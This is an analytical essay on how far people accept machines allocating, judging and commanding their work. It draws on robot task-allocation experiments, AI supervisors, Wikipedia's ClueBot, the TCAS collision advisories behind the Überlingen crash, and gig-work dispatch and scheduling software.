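Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, set up a small imitation factory in a laboratory. A participant, a robot and an experimenter acting as an assistant had to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Someone had to fetch each kit from a station, checking its contents on the way, and someone had to build it. The robot could only fetch, and took two minutes to fetch each kit. Only one worker could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish building a kit within ten minutes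 of starting to fetch it.

Twenty-four people recruited around a university campus tried three arrangements in varying order. In one, the participant decided who did what. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Who allocated the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
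| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| The participant for themselves, the robot for the others | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

The team was nearly six minutes faster with the robot in charge of allocation than with the participant in charge. But 285 of the 347 seconds it saved were planning time, and only 62 were assembly time. A factory that used the same plan for ten runs would spread the planning over all of them, and the robot's advantage would shrink to about 90 seconds a run. Participants also planned for the whole team only once, and might have become quicker with practice. They certainly did at assembly, where the average time fell by 66 seconds between the first trial and the third. (That is about as much as the robot's allocation saved, which is why it mattered that the order varied.)

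Participants in the experiment by Gombolay and colleagues said they would be most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the work, and least willing if they had to allocate it all themselves. The researchers had expected them to like partial control best. One participant said that planning for three workers was "a headache". But a participant who preferred to be in charge found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

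This is good evidence that people can be content to have a machine assign their work, at least for 15 minutes. It is less clear what they were agreeing to, because under all three arrangements the robot's software ordered the tasks and told each worker when to start the next one. Even participants who allocated every task themselves worked to the software's timing, and nobody tried the job without it. Participants received figures for how long each worker took only when they allocated some of the tasks, so when the robot allocated them all, they had little to check its plan against.

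Some participants wanted the robot to "assign tasks but allow the person to override them", for example if they became bored or overwhelmed. The robot's plan would then have been a proposal. None of the three arrangements allowed this, so the results don't show how many people would have overridden the plan, or whether they would have liked it as much if they had to explain overriding it to a supervisor.

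The researchers then repeated the experiment with a human co-leader instead of the robot. The co-leader worked at the robot's pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same scheduling algorithm produced the schedule. Participants felt that the human co-leader liked, trusted and respected them more than the robot had. How much of the allocation the robot did had affected their answers to most of the questions about trust, understanding and teamwork, but how much the human did clearly affected only their satisfaction with the team's performance and whether they thought the team had worked as fast as possible.

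People may therefore have liked the robot as an allocator largely because it was a robot. It took two minutes to fetch a box, which made it a weak teammate, and planning was probably the most impressive thing it did. The result doesn't establish that people generally like to give up control over their tasks.

When people chose their own tasks alongside the robot, they also took on about 12 per cent more work than it would have given them, whereas they took on about 11 per cent less alongside a human co-leader. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that the extra work might be a novelty effect that would wear off. If it didn't, workers whose firm let them pick their own tasks to protect their independence could end up working longer days.

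### When the machine picks which cases people see

A machine can also allocate work by keeping what it can do and passing on the rest. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), using pictures of everyday objects and animals. Participants had to choose the right label for each picture from ten options. The AI was an image-recognition network that scored every possible label, and each score can be read as the probability that the label was correct. In some conditions people could hand pictures to the AI, and in another the AI handed pictures to people. The two main studies had 902 participants.

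People and AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI delegated, but not when people did, even though they showed little or no dislike of using the AI. The AI benefited even from participants who weren't very good at the task. The researchers taught some of the people who delegated a sensible rule, which was to label a picture if they were sure of the answer and hand it over if they weren't. They followed the rule diligently but improved only slightly, because they were often wrong about what they knew.

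An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose there are ten pictures, and the AI alone would get eight right. It has high confidence on seven and gets them all right. It has low confidence on the other three and would get only one right. If it passes those three to a person who gets two right, the total rises to nine.

Now suppose the person does the delegating. She would get seven pictures right alone, and if she knew which seven, she could hand the other three to the AI. It might get two of those right, for a total of nine again. But if she is sure about seven pictures and wrong about two of them, she gets only five right. Even if the AI gets two of the other three, the total is seven, which is fewer than the AI would get right alone.

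On performance, this is a strong argument for letting a machine allocate work. But the AI here wasn't commanding anybody, because it passed on pictures without telling people how to label them, and their answers stood. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people had real authority over the pictures that the AI was unsure about and none over the others, so nobody would check a picture that the AI had confidently mislabeled.

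A bank or hospital that copied this arrangement would have to set how unsure the system must be before a person sees a case. Whoever can change that threshold controls how much people decide, and may not handle any cases themselves. The people who do handle them would get only the cases the system was unsure about. Fügener and colleagues measured the accuracy of this division of work, so their result doesn't show whether people would want to work this way for years. Image recognition has improved a good deal since these experiments, so people would probably have less to add on pictures like these.

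### Instructions that people ought to refuse

Other researchers ran four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, to compare how far people followed unethical instructions from a human supervisor and from an AI supervisor. In the first, online participants, paid $1 each, played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They read about Jamie Williams, a personal assistant who earned $38,500 a year and was the single parent of a two-year-old, and proposed a pay cut of up to $5,000. Their supervisor then told them that single parents were likely to be absent more often and that the cut should be $4,151. Finally, the participants gave their own recommendation.

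The researchers wanted participants to take this as an instruction and not as advice, so they told them that the supervisor would evaluate their performance and be responsible for their promotions and pay rises. That makes it much closer to a command than anything in the Lego factory. Participants consistently followed the AI supervisor less than the human one, including in a later experiment with real incentives. This seems to have been partly because they thought the AI had less of a mind, meaning less ability to feel or plan. The researchers tested this explanation by varying how much of a mind the supervisors appeared to have.

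A pay cut for being a single parent is at or beyond the edge of what Simon's employee would accept without thinking. The experiments therefore suggest that the zone of acceptance may be narrower for machines, but they don't show whether people comply any differently with ordinary instructions inside it. Ana might go where the program sends her as readily as where her manager does, and still balk sooner if the program told her to overcharge a customer than if her manager did.

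Participants who were uneasy about $4,151 could also comply in part by recommending, say, $2,500. Many instructions at work, such as being told to go to the delivery bay, can't be partly followed.

### Being judged by a machine

People seem to resist more when a machine grades their work, which did not happen in the Lego factory. The best-documented case, though not an experiment, is ClueBot, a program Wikipedia introduced in 2010 that removes spam, profanity and deliberate falsehoods from articles without waiting for a person to agree. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study in which Jason Thatcher and colleagues analysed weeks of public debate about the bot among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during its approval process.

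The bot was catching about 70 per cent of vandalism at the time, but this figure doesn't show how many honest edits it removed by mistake. If 500 out of 10,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would remove 350 of them. If it also removed 1 per cent of the other 9,500, that would add 95 honest edits, more than a fifth of everything it removed.

Contributors pushed back, so the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. The contributors couldn't change the bot themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could go back to the developers. The error rate fell over time, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. An employee who dislikes a score from a program their employer bought may have no such committee to complain to.

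The bot's power to act alone mainly sped up the undoing of bad edits. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) looked at four periods in the first half of 2011, lasting from days to weeks, when a version called ClueBot NG had stopped working. Wikipedia took almost twice as long to undo bad edits during these periods. A smaller share of edits was undone while the bot was down, but people and other tools eventually undid the bad ones. Wikipedia could therefore have chosen to manage without an automatic judge, though vandalism would have stayed up for longer.

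According to the German project reframe[Tech], German-language Wikipedia doesn't let tools such as ClueBot NG delete contributions on their own, and instead uses software called Huggle, which draws on the same data to help people pick out vandalism. The software advises an editor, who makes the decision. Yet the German version has also struggled to keep its contributors. Newcomers whose first paragraph is deleted within seconds may not care much whether a person or a program deleted it.

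The debates that Thatcher's team studied show how committed volunteers respond to a machine judge, but they probably understate how many people objected to it. reframe[Tech] reports research which found that other editors were undoing a rapidly growing share of newcomers' edits, although the proportion of newcomers acting in good faith had not changed, and that many potentially valuable authors had turned away. People who gave up after one rejected edit were unlikely to spend weeks arguing about bot policy.

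Paid workers may respond less openly, with lower-quality work that an employer who looked only at quantity might not notice. In one experiment, workers who knew that an AI would judge their output did lower-quality work, for a given quantity, than workers who expected a human judge. The difference appeared whether people or a language model graded the quality. The workers with an AI judge were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, but that didn't appear to explain the difference in quality.

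Attitudes to AI supervisors are mixed. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that people chose to be monitored at work by AI rather than by human supervisors, perhaps because software doesn't seem to judge them. Höddinghaus and colleagues (2021) found that people credited AI supervisors with more integrity than human ones but less benevolence. Yam and colleagues (2022) found that people who got negative feedback from a robot felt more abused the more humanlike it was. If people are also more likely to follow instructions from a machine that seems to have a mind, a humanlike design could make a robot boss both more effective and more hurtful.

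### What volunteers can show about command

These findings may well mean that people accept assignments from machines but not judgements or orders. But the studies differed in their participants, machines and stakes, and no participant was asked to accept a machine's assignments and then its penalties for refusing them.

People said they liked the robot's allocation because they wanted to be rid of a tedious calculation and thought the robot was better at it. Those are reasons to use a good planner, but not to let it punish anyone. A participant who was glad to hand over the planning hadn't agreed to lose pay for fetching the kits in the wrong order.

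Willingness also depends on what the machine is deciding. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people what they wanted from an adviser on health and finance. People preferred to get a set of options with a recommendation from a human expert, but just the options from an AI. So people who would let a robot divide up boxes of Lego may not want an AI to recommend what to do with their savings. Wiesenfeld and Nov add that many people nevertheless use AI systems that make decisions for them, so what people say they prefer may not be a reliable guide to what they accept.

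Laboratory volunteers can leave, which in one respect makes their behaviour better evidence than that of employees. Somebody who follows a robot's plan when they could freely refuse is probably content with it, or at least doesn't mind it, whereas Ana may follow the rota only because she needs the job. But these experiments can't reproduce that need, which is the main thing that makes an instruction hard to refuse. Interviews with people who work under real scheduling and dispatch systems are better evidence about that.

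The lack of consequences in the laboratory could also exaggerate the difference between human and machine bosses. Suppose Ana would pay £20 to avoid an order from a program but nothing to avoid the same order from her manager. In a laboratory, where refusing carries no penalty, she refuses the program and obeys the manager. In the shop, refusing either of them could lose her a job that is worth £1,560 a year to her. Even if the chance of dismissal is only 5 per cent, refusing costs her £78 on average, so she obeys both, and her behaviour doesn't show that she dislikes the program's orders as much as before.

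Volunteers in these experiments may also be obeying the researcher rather than the machine. The participants in the Lego factory had agreed to take part in an experiment, and the researcher had told them how the team would work. They may have accepted the robot's assignments as part of that agreement.

An experiment could get closer to command by varying only the penalty for overriding the machine. Everyone would receive the same plan from the same machine and could override any assignment, but half of them would lose part of their bonus each time they did. If people overrode 30 per cent of assignments when there was no penalty and 5 per cent when it cost them a pound, then those facing the penalty would be accepting about a quarter of their assignments only because of it. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a human planner to test whether people need a bigger penalty to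 obey a machine than to obey a person.

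## Collision warnings that pilots are required to obey

Airline pilots can get opposite instructions from a machine and a person, with less than a minute to act. Unlike the volunteers in the Lego factory, they are at work, and a wrong choice can kill them and their passengers. When two airliners are on course to collide, a synthetic voice in each cockpit calls out "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". Before 2003, international rules let pilots use their own judgement about whether to follow this call, known officially as a "resolution advisory". They must now follow it even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite.

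### How the system picks a manoeuvre

The voice comes from TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works without equipment on the ground. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of an accident, the TCAS computer sends radio signals to aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead, and their transponders automatically reply with their altitude. The computer uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's position and closing speed, and then how many seconds remain until that aircraft is at its closest.

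Above 20,000 feet, the crew gets a "traffic advisory" when that time drops below 48 seconds. The voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they shouldn't manoeuvre yet because the display isn't precise enough to steer by. If the time drops to 35 seconds and the aircraft are still going to pass too close, the crew gets a resolution advisory. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

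Pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, and an aircraft in level flight then needs about three more to reach the required climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. At that rate, which is 25 feet a second, it can move about 675 feet in the roughly 27 seconds left before the closest point. Each further second that the pilots spend discussing the warning reduces that distance by 25 feet. If the gap isn't opening fast enough, the system can order 2,500 feet a minute or the opposite direction.

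TCAS picks an advisory using rules that engineers wrote. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a large table that a computer works out in advance from a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave. For each situation, the computer finds the advisory with the lowest expected penalty, counting a collision as far worse than a needless alarm. The new method affects which advisory a crew gets and when, but not what the crew has to do about it.

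### Two workable plans over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing routes near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, one controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He kept moving to another screen to guide a late arrival into a nearby airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual collision alarm. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried eleven times to phone him.

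| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | "Climb, climb", just as the crew starts to descend | "Descend, descend"; the crew complies | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Busy with the late arrival, doesn't hear it |
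| 8 | "Increase climb" | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction. A copilot said that the system was telling them to climb, and the instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?", and then the controller came back on the radio to hurry them. (The copilot was sitting behind the two pilots and had no official function on the flight.)

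The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan while the Boeing's crew followed the warning system's. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller meant the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. The aircraft met about 1,100 feet below their original height, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it. The warning system's plan was for the Tupolev to climb while the Boeing descended, and the FAA concludes that this would also have prevented the collision.

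Both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's flight manual described controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator had based its training on an American circular that told pilots to respond to an advisory immediately. The international rules said that nothing in the TCAS procedures should prevent pilots from exercising their "best judgement and full authority", so the Tupolev's crew were entitled to weigh the advisory against the controller's instruction.

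Such contradictions had happened before. In January 2001, a Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS advised a climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. The 747's pilots avoided a collision by diving, which seriously injured nine people. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a controller who was busy with another conflict and told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was less than five nautical miles from an ATR 72 at the same height. A few seconds later, the ATR's crew got an advisory to descend too. A controller who notices a conflict late is likely to step in at about the same time as TCAS, so the two will sometimes disagree when there is no time to resolve the disagreement.

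### Why the crews can't each decide for themselves

Ana and Ben had a similar problem in the shop, but Ana knew that Ben was already heading for the stockroom. The Tupolev's crew had little chance to find out what the Boeing's crew would do next, and each crew's right choice depended on what the other did.

Suppose each of two crews follows its advisory in 95 per cent of encounters and flies the other way in the remaining 5 per cent because its pilots have judged the situation differently. Both crews comply in about 90 per cent of encounters. In 0.25 per cent, both do the opposite and still miss each other. In the remaining 9.5 per cent, only one crew complies, so both aircraft climb or both descend. The plan therefore fails nearly twice as often as each crew disobeys its advisory, and the crew that obeyed is in as much danger as the one that didn't.

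Ignoring an advisory is usually less dangerous than manoeuvring against it, because an aircraft that stays level leaves room for the other one to get out of the way. In 2000, German guidance already let pilots disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and knew they didn't need to move, but told them never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, since the system might be coordinating with the other aircraft without their knowledge.

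Both crews need to follow the same plan, and it should come from TCAS rather than the controller for two reasons. First, the controller had worse information. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS recalculates every second. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was to their left. He could learn of the TCAS advisories only from a pilot, because the equipment didn't send them to the ground. Second, TCAS is meant for occasions when air traffic control has already failed, so making it wait for a controller's agreement would defeat its purpose.

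The BFU therefore objected to a German regulation that called the system's output a "recommendation". It accepted that in principle the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that a pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS provides. On that view, TCAS passes Raz's test for when people should obey, because pilots want to avoid the other aircraft and, in those 35 seconds, are more likely to do so if they obey.

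The argument depends on the system being good, and the version at Überlingen had a weakness. It could reverse its advisories if a crew went the wrong way, but only under strict conditions, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so the system did not reverse its advisories. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that this flaw and an ambiguous spoken instruction together created a risk of one collision every three years in European airspace. Pilots who heard the instruction, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", sometimes adjusted it in the wrong direction. Version 7.1, which the standards bodies published in 2008, permits more reversals and replaces the ambiguous instruction with "level off, level off".

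### The duty to follow the advisory

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for air travel, adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, which took effect that November. According to IATA's current guidance for airlines, *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, pilots must switch off the autopilot and follow the advisory promptly, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They must tell the controller at once if this means departing from their instructions, and return to their assigned height once they hear that the conflict is over. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path in the meantime.

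According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, the main exception is for a greater danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling. The duty is therefore pre-emptive in Raz's sense, within limits. The advisory displaces the controller's instruction and the pilots' own views about how best to avoid the other aircraft, but not the need to avoid terrain. The exception also addresses some of Quigley's worry about facts that the rule-makers didn't foresee, though a crew still has to recognise an exception within a few seconds.

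In November 2003, ICAO and the regulators and airlines that apply its rules began requiring pilots to follow TCAS advisories. The software and the words pilots heard were the same as the year before. A pilot who doesn't comply now needs an excuse, which makes the advisory a command by the definition used here, although the people giving the command are far from the aircraft. The 2001 American circular allowed a crew to disregard an advisory if they could definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but said that a crew who didn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation".

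The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents pilots, told a congressional hearing in 1992 that it wanted TCAS to be an emergency system of last resort, one that pilots trusted completely and had to obey: "you respond to it in a mandatory sense". Pilots can have good reason to want to be bound by a system's output, particularly when the other aircraft's crew is bound too. Workers who get their shifts from a program may never have had the chance to ask for such an obligation or to refuse it.

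Pilots also have a switch that turns the advisories off and leaves only the "traffic, traffic" warnings. The rules allow this mode only in certain cases, such as after an engine failure, and not just because the advisories are a nuisance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, found this mode in use at altitude for at least five minutes on 696 of 122,068 airline flights over two weeks. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected it by mistake.

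### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski also used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check whether crews followed the advisories. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not assess 144 of them because the data didn't include the vertical speed limit the crew had to respect. The percentages below exclude those 144.

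| Response | Strict method, after 8 seconds | Strict method, after 12 seconds | Method allowing for reaction time, after 8 seconds | Method allowing for reaction time, after 12 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 38 | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| Too weak | 24 | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| None | not separate | not separate | 9 | 6 |
| Opposite direction | 34 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive | 5 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

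The best-known figures come from the first column. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), quotes 38 per cent correct responses and 34 per cent in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal gives 33 per cent opposite, out of 1,184 advisories. Those numbers appear to come from the study's first edition, before the researchers removed some duplicates.

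The strict method counts a third of pilots as flying towards the danger, but most of them probably weren't. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when its crew hears "level off". The pilot reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at the expected rate, by about 480 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute. The strict method uses only the vertical speed at that moment, so it can count this as flying the wrong way, though the pilot has done what the rules ask. The second method counts it as compliance. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method exaggerates the number of opposite responses, but they would want data from the aircraft to be sure.

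With or without the allowance for reaction time, crews correctly followed at most about a third of the most urgent advisories, those to climb or descend. Of the 38 aircraft that were flying level when such an advisory came, as both aircraft were at Überlingen, two had complied fully after eight seconds and 24 showed no detectable response. Slow reactions alone don't explain this. Thirty-five crews hadn't responded to a "climb" advisory after eight seconds, and in the 22 cases where the advisory was still in force four seconds later, none of them had begun to climb as it required.

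Earlier radar studies also found that pilots often didn't comply. In one, pilots in the United States followed 41 per cent of climb advisories and 59 per cent of descend advisories. In another, pilots around three major European airports followed 60 per cent of climb and descend advisories combined. Researchers have used different tests of compliance, so these numbers don't show that pilots have become less compliant.

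EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries for *TCAS RA Not Followed*, and the pilots' answers suggested that crews failed to follow only 15 per cent of advisories. This figure is closer to the radar results than it looks. By the more generous method, about 10 per cent of crews made no response or an opposite one, and pilots who responded weakly may well have thought they were complying.

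The radar study couldn't show why crews didn't comply. In the survey, the main reason, accounting for 45 per cent of cases, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft. IFALPA warns that the aircraft pilots see through the window may not be the one on the display. Seeing the traffic can't be the whole explanation, because crews often failed to comply at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster and are harder to spot.

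Experience may also teach pilots to discount the warnings. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, which are typically issued when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards a height that would keep it 1,000 feet from the other one anyway. A crew that carries on to the height the controller assigned will usually come to no harm, and Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots do this. Pilots who have done it several times without harm may respond late when the danger is real. For the few descend advisories in which the aircraft came very close, the average gap was 407 feet when crews complied, 295 when they responded too weakly and 60 when they went the wrong way, though the last figure rests on only two cases.

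Training and supervision seem to make some difference. By the more lenient way of counting, airline crews correctly followed 59 per cent of advisories and business aircraft crews 40 per cent. Michalski and Drozdowski want operators to monitor how their crews respond and to tell the crews the results. Pilots can often neglect a strict duty without anyone raising it with them, whereas Ana's program recorded every refusal.

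The word "advisory" doesn't reliably show whether people must follow an output, and people may not follow it even when they must. Regulators gave TCAS's advisories precedence over a controller's instructions, but pilots kept much of the real authority because they held the controls. The advisories remain mandatory even when compliance is low.

### Letting the autopilot comply

Airbus has responded to the compliance figures by giving pilots less to do. On aircraft with its automatic function, if the autopilot is on, it flies the climb or descent while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it and take over. If they are flying by hand, they follow guidance on their instruments through the manoeuvre.

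An autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself neither advises nor commands the crew, because they don't have to do anything. Compliance becomes the default, so a crew that is startled or still arguing about what the controller said will comply, whereas without the function it would not. If the Tupolev had had such an autopilot, the aircraft could have climbed without anyone answering the copilot's question, provided the instructor did not intervene to obey the controller.

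The pilots still have to recognise the rare case in which the manoeuvre would fly them into a mountain, and they have no more time to do it than before. But they can use that time to look for a reason to intervene, instead of turning off the autopilot and trying to reach the right vertical speed themselves.

Airbus also has a function that aims to prevent unnecessary advisories in crowded airspace. It makes the aircraft approach its assigned altitude more gently when traffic is nearby, so that TCAS is less likely to falsely predict a collision. Crews who hear fewer false alarms may be more likely to believe later ones.

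## Scheduling and dispatch software that directs workers

Drivers for Uber and similar companies get most of their instructions from software, as trip offers on their phones. A driver can accept or decline each offer, but the app can record every refusal. Whether the app is only listing available work or directing drivers depends on what happens to those who decline.

### How an app picks a driver

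Suppose two passengers ask for a car at almost the same moment, and two drivers, Dana and Emil, are free. The table shows how many minutes each driver is from each passenger.

| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 2 | 3 |
| Emil | 4 | 10 |

If a dispatch program sends the nearest driver to whoever asked first, one driver, Dana, goes to passenger 1 and another, Emil, goes to passenger 2, and the passengers wait a total of 12 minutes. If it holds both requests for a few seconds and compares the possible pairings, it can send Dana to passenger 2 and Emil to passenger 1, which cuts the total wait to 7 minutes. Matching in batches applies this principle to many more cars. Uber has a system called "batched matching", one of several that drivers asked about in a court case summarised by WageIndicator, a website on pay and labour law.

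So far this is coordination, and Dana might well agree with the plan if she saw the table. But she sees only an offer that takes her past a closer passenger. If she declines, passenger 2 has to wait for another driver, so the company has a good reason to discourage refusals. It also has a commercial reason to do so when the trip is badly paid or the passenger is drunk.

### What makes an offer hard to refuse

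Dana loses the fare when she refuses a trip. Refusing is harder when the app, or the company behind it, also uses her refusals in other decisions. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had taken rides they thought unsafe because they feared that refusing would hurt their ratings and that they might lose their accounts.

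Drivers may accept trips they don't want even if they only suspect that refusing will harm them. Suppose that losing her account would cost Dana, a driver, €1,500 before she found other work, and that she would pay €5 to avoid a particular trip. She should accept the trip if she thinks refusing would raise her chance of losing the account by more than 1 in 300. Even if the company ignores refusals, she will take the trip if other drivers have told her otherwise and she guesses that the added risk is 1 in 100. A company that keeps its rules secret can therefore get much of the obedience that a penalty would produce without ever imposing one.

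Ratings also give passengers influence over how drivers work. Suppose a ride-hailing company suspends drivers whose average falls below 4.6 stars, and a driver named Dana averages 4.7 from 100 passengers. Three one-star ratings would lower her average to 4.59. If three passengers in a row want her to speed or to squeeze five people into the car, she has a strong reason to do as they ask, though nobody at the company has told her to.

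An app can also control access to future work. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, a court in Bologna found in 2020 that the delivery company Deliveroo's scheduling system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The riders kept their accounts but were less likely to get the hours they wanted.

The heaviest penalty is deactivation, when the company shuts a worker out of the app. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

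Researchers have called this arrangement algorithmic management since 2015, when Min Kyung Lee and three colleagues used the term in a study of Uber and Lyft. A year later, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark found that Uber had a great deal of control over critical aspects of its drivers' work, while the drivers had little. David Stark and Ivana Pais argued in 2020 that algorithmic management differs from older forms of management because platforms have rankings but no hierarchy of ranks, and their monitoring isn't disciplinary. They seem right about the lack of hierarchy, since Dana has no supervisor and no prospect of becoming one, but their claim about discipline is harder to accept when a driver loses an account because of low ratings.

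### When disagreeing needs a reason

Most studies of algorithmic management have covered one industry at a time. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, compared three. They interviewed 16 people in the United States, six in health care, five in finance and five in management, at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each, and had them show how they used their AI systems. ("AI" here includes software that follows fixed rules.) They concluded that the systems played three roles, which they called assistant, arbiter and manager.

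The health care systems assisted doctors by suggesting diagnoses or marking possible abnormalities on scans. The doctors made the final decision and were responsible for it. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan was of a kind it might misread. He wanted help checking its output, which was already part of his job.

In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff explained the results to customers. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell the other that he was sorry and didn't know why. Two branch managers had seen applicants who went bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system failed to account for these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to add that information. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority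 asymmetry, because staff answer for decisions they don't make. It resembles the double bind that human-factors researchers had described in people who supervise machines.

Some of the systems in the five management interviews were scheduling programs, while those used by a recruiting director and a marketing manager only made recommendations. Lee and colleagues classed all five as managers. They count a system as a manager if the organisation expects people to follow its output and to justify departing from it, and as an assistant if evaluating and overriding the output is an ordinary part of the job.

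The recruiting director's account shows why they needed such a test. Like the radiologist's software, his made recommendations that he was free to disagree with. But his team usually went along with them, and anyone who chose differently had to explain why. Once a recommendation had appeared, he said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". His colleagues' expectations were enough to turn the advice into an instruction, without an explicit rule from his employer.

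A recruiting director who picks an unusual candidate would probably have to defend that choice to the team even without software. But in these interviews, agreeing with the system needed less defence than disagreeing with it. An organisation could check for this difference by looking at when it asks for reasons. If the director has to write a paragraph to reject the top candidate on the list but nothing to accept her, the list has a privileged position, however the software's manual describes it.

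The study is small. Each role corresponds to one line of work, so, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, they can't tell whether the workers' needs came from the role, the industry or both. They chose the three fields because they expected AI to have a different position in each, so it isn't surprising that they found three roles. The test doesn't depend on this, and anyone could apply it to a hospital where doctors have to explain why they didn't follow a suggested diagnosis.

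### Workers who ignored the schedule

A system can pass the test for a manager and still have trouble getting people to follow its instructions. One interviewee, a crew member at a chain, described a program that assigned workers to stations. Someone sent by his employer checked whether the crew were following it and nagged them when they weren't. They would then follow it for a while, he said, but "eventually, we just go back to what we want". Another crew member said it was like having a new manager, with someone coming in once a week to check that they were using the system properly.

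The program allocated the work, but its allocation mattered only on the days when a human inspector enforced it. Like the pilots who often didn't follow mandatory collision advisories, the crew kept a good deal of real authority because they were the ones at the stations. Warehouse workers in another study that Lee and colleagues cite played "work games" that let them subvert the company's measurements while appearing to comply.

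The first crew member also complained about the schedule. Three people started at 4.30 and finished at noon, and the same one was "always, always at the bar". He suspected that the program favoured whoever was faster. If it had picked one of the three at random each morning, the chance of the same person getting the bar ten times in a row would be about 1 in 20,000. So he had good reason to think there was a rule, but he couldn't find out whether it was based on speed or something less defensible. An explanation of one morning's assignment wouldn't have helped him much, since any single assignment could be reasonable. He needed to see several weeks of assignments and the criteria used to make them.

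A supply chain analyst complained that some people say they don't care and do their own thing, but when they ignore the system's output "it breaks everything for everyone else". He worked elsewhere, so he wasn't answering the crew's complaint in particular, but managers in many workplaces could make the same case for compliance.

He is right about people who abandon a plan that others are still following. If Ana leaves the till without telling anybody, Ben stays in the stockroom and customers wait. In a supply chain, the people who suffer may be in another building, where they can't see what went wrong. But the crew at the chain seem to have drifted back to their own arrangement together. If three people agree who works where, their plan may be about as good as the program's. His argument would then also count against an inspector making only one of them return to the official schedule.

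A team can also need a common plan and still let people change it. That need may justify a rule that workers tell their colleagues before they swap stations, or that they don't swap during the busiest hour. To justify a penalty for every departure, an employer would have to show that changes are so disruptive, or so hard to communicate, that people can't be left to arrange them. The pilots of two aircraft half a minute apart couldn't be left to arrange changes themselves, but the staff of a coffee bar at six in the morning probably can be.

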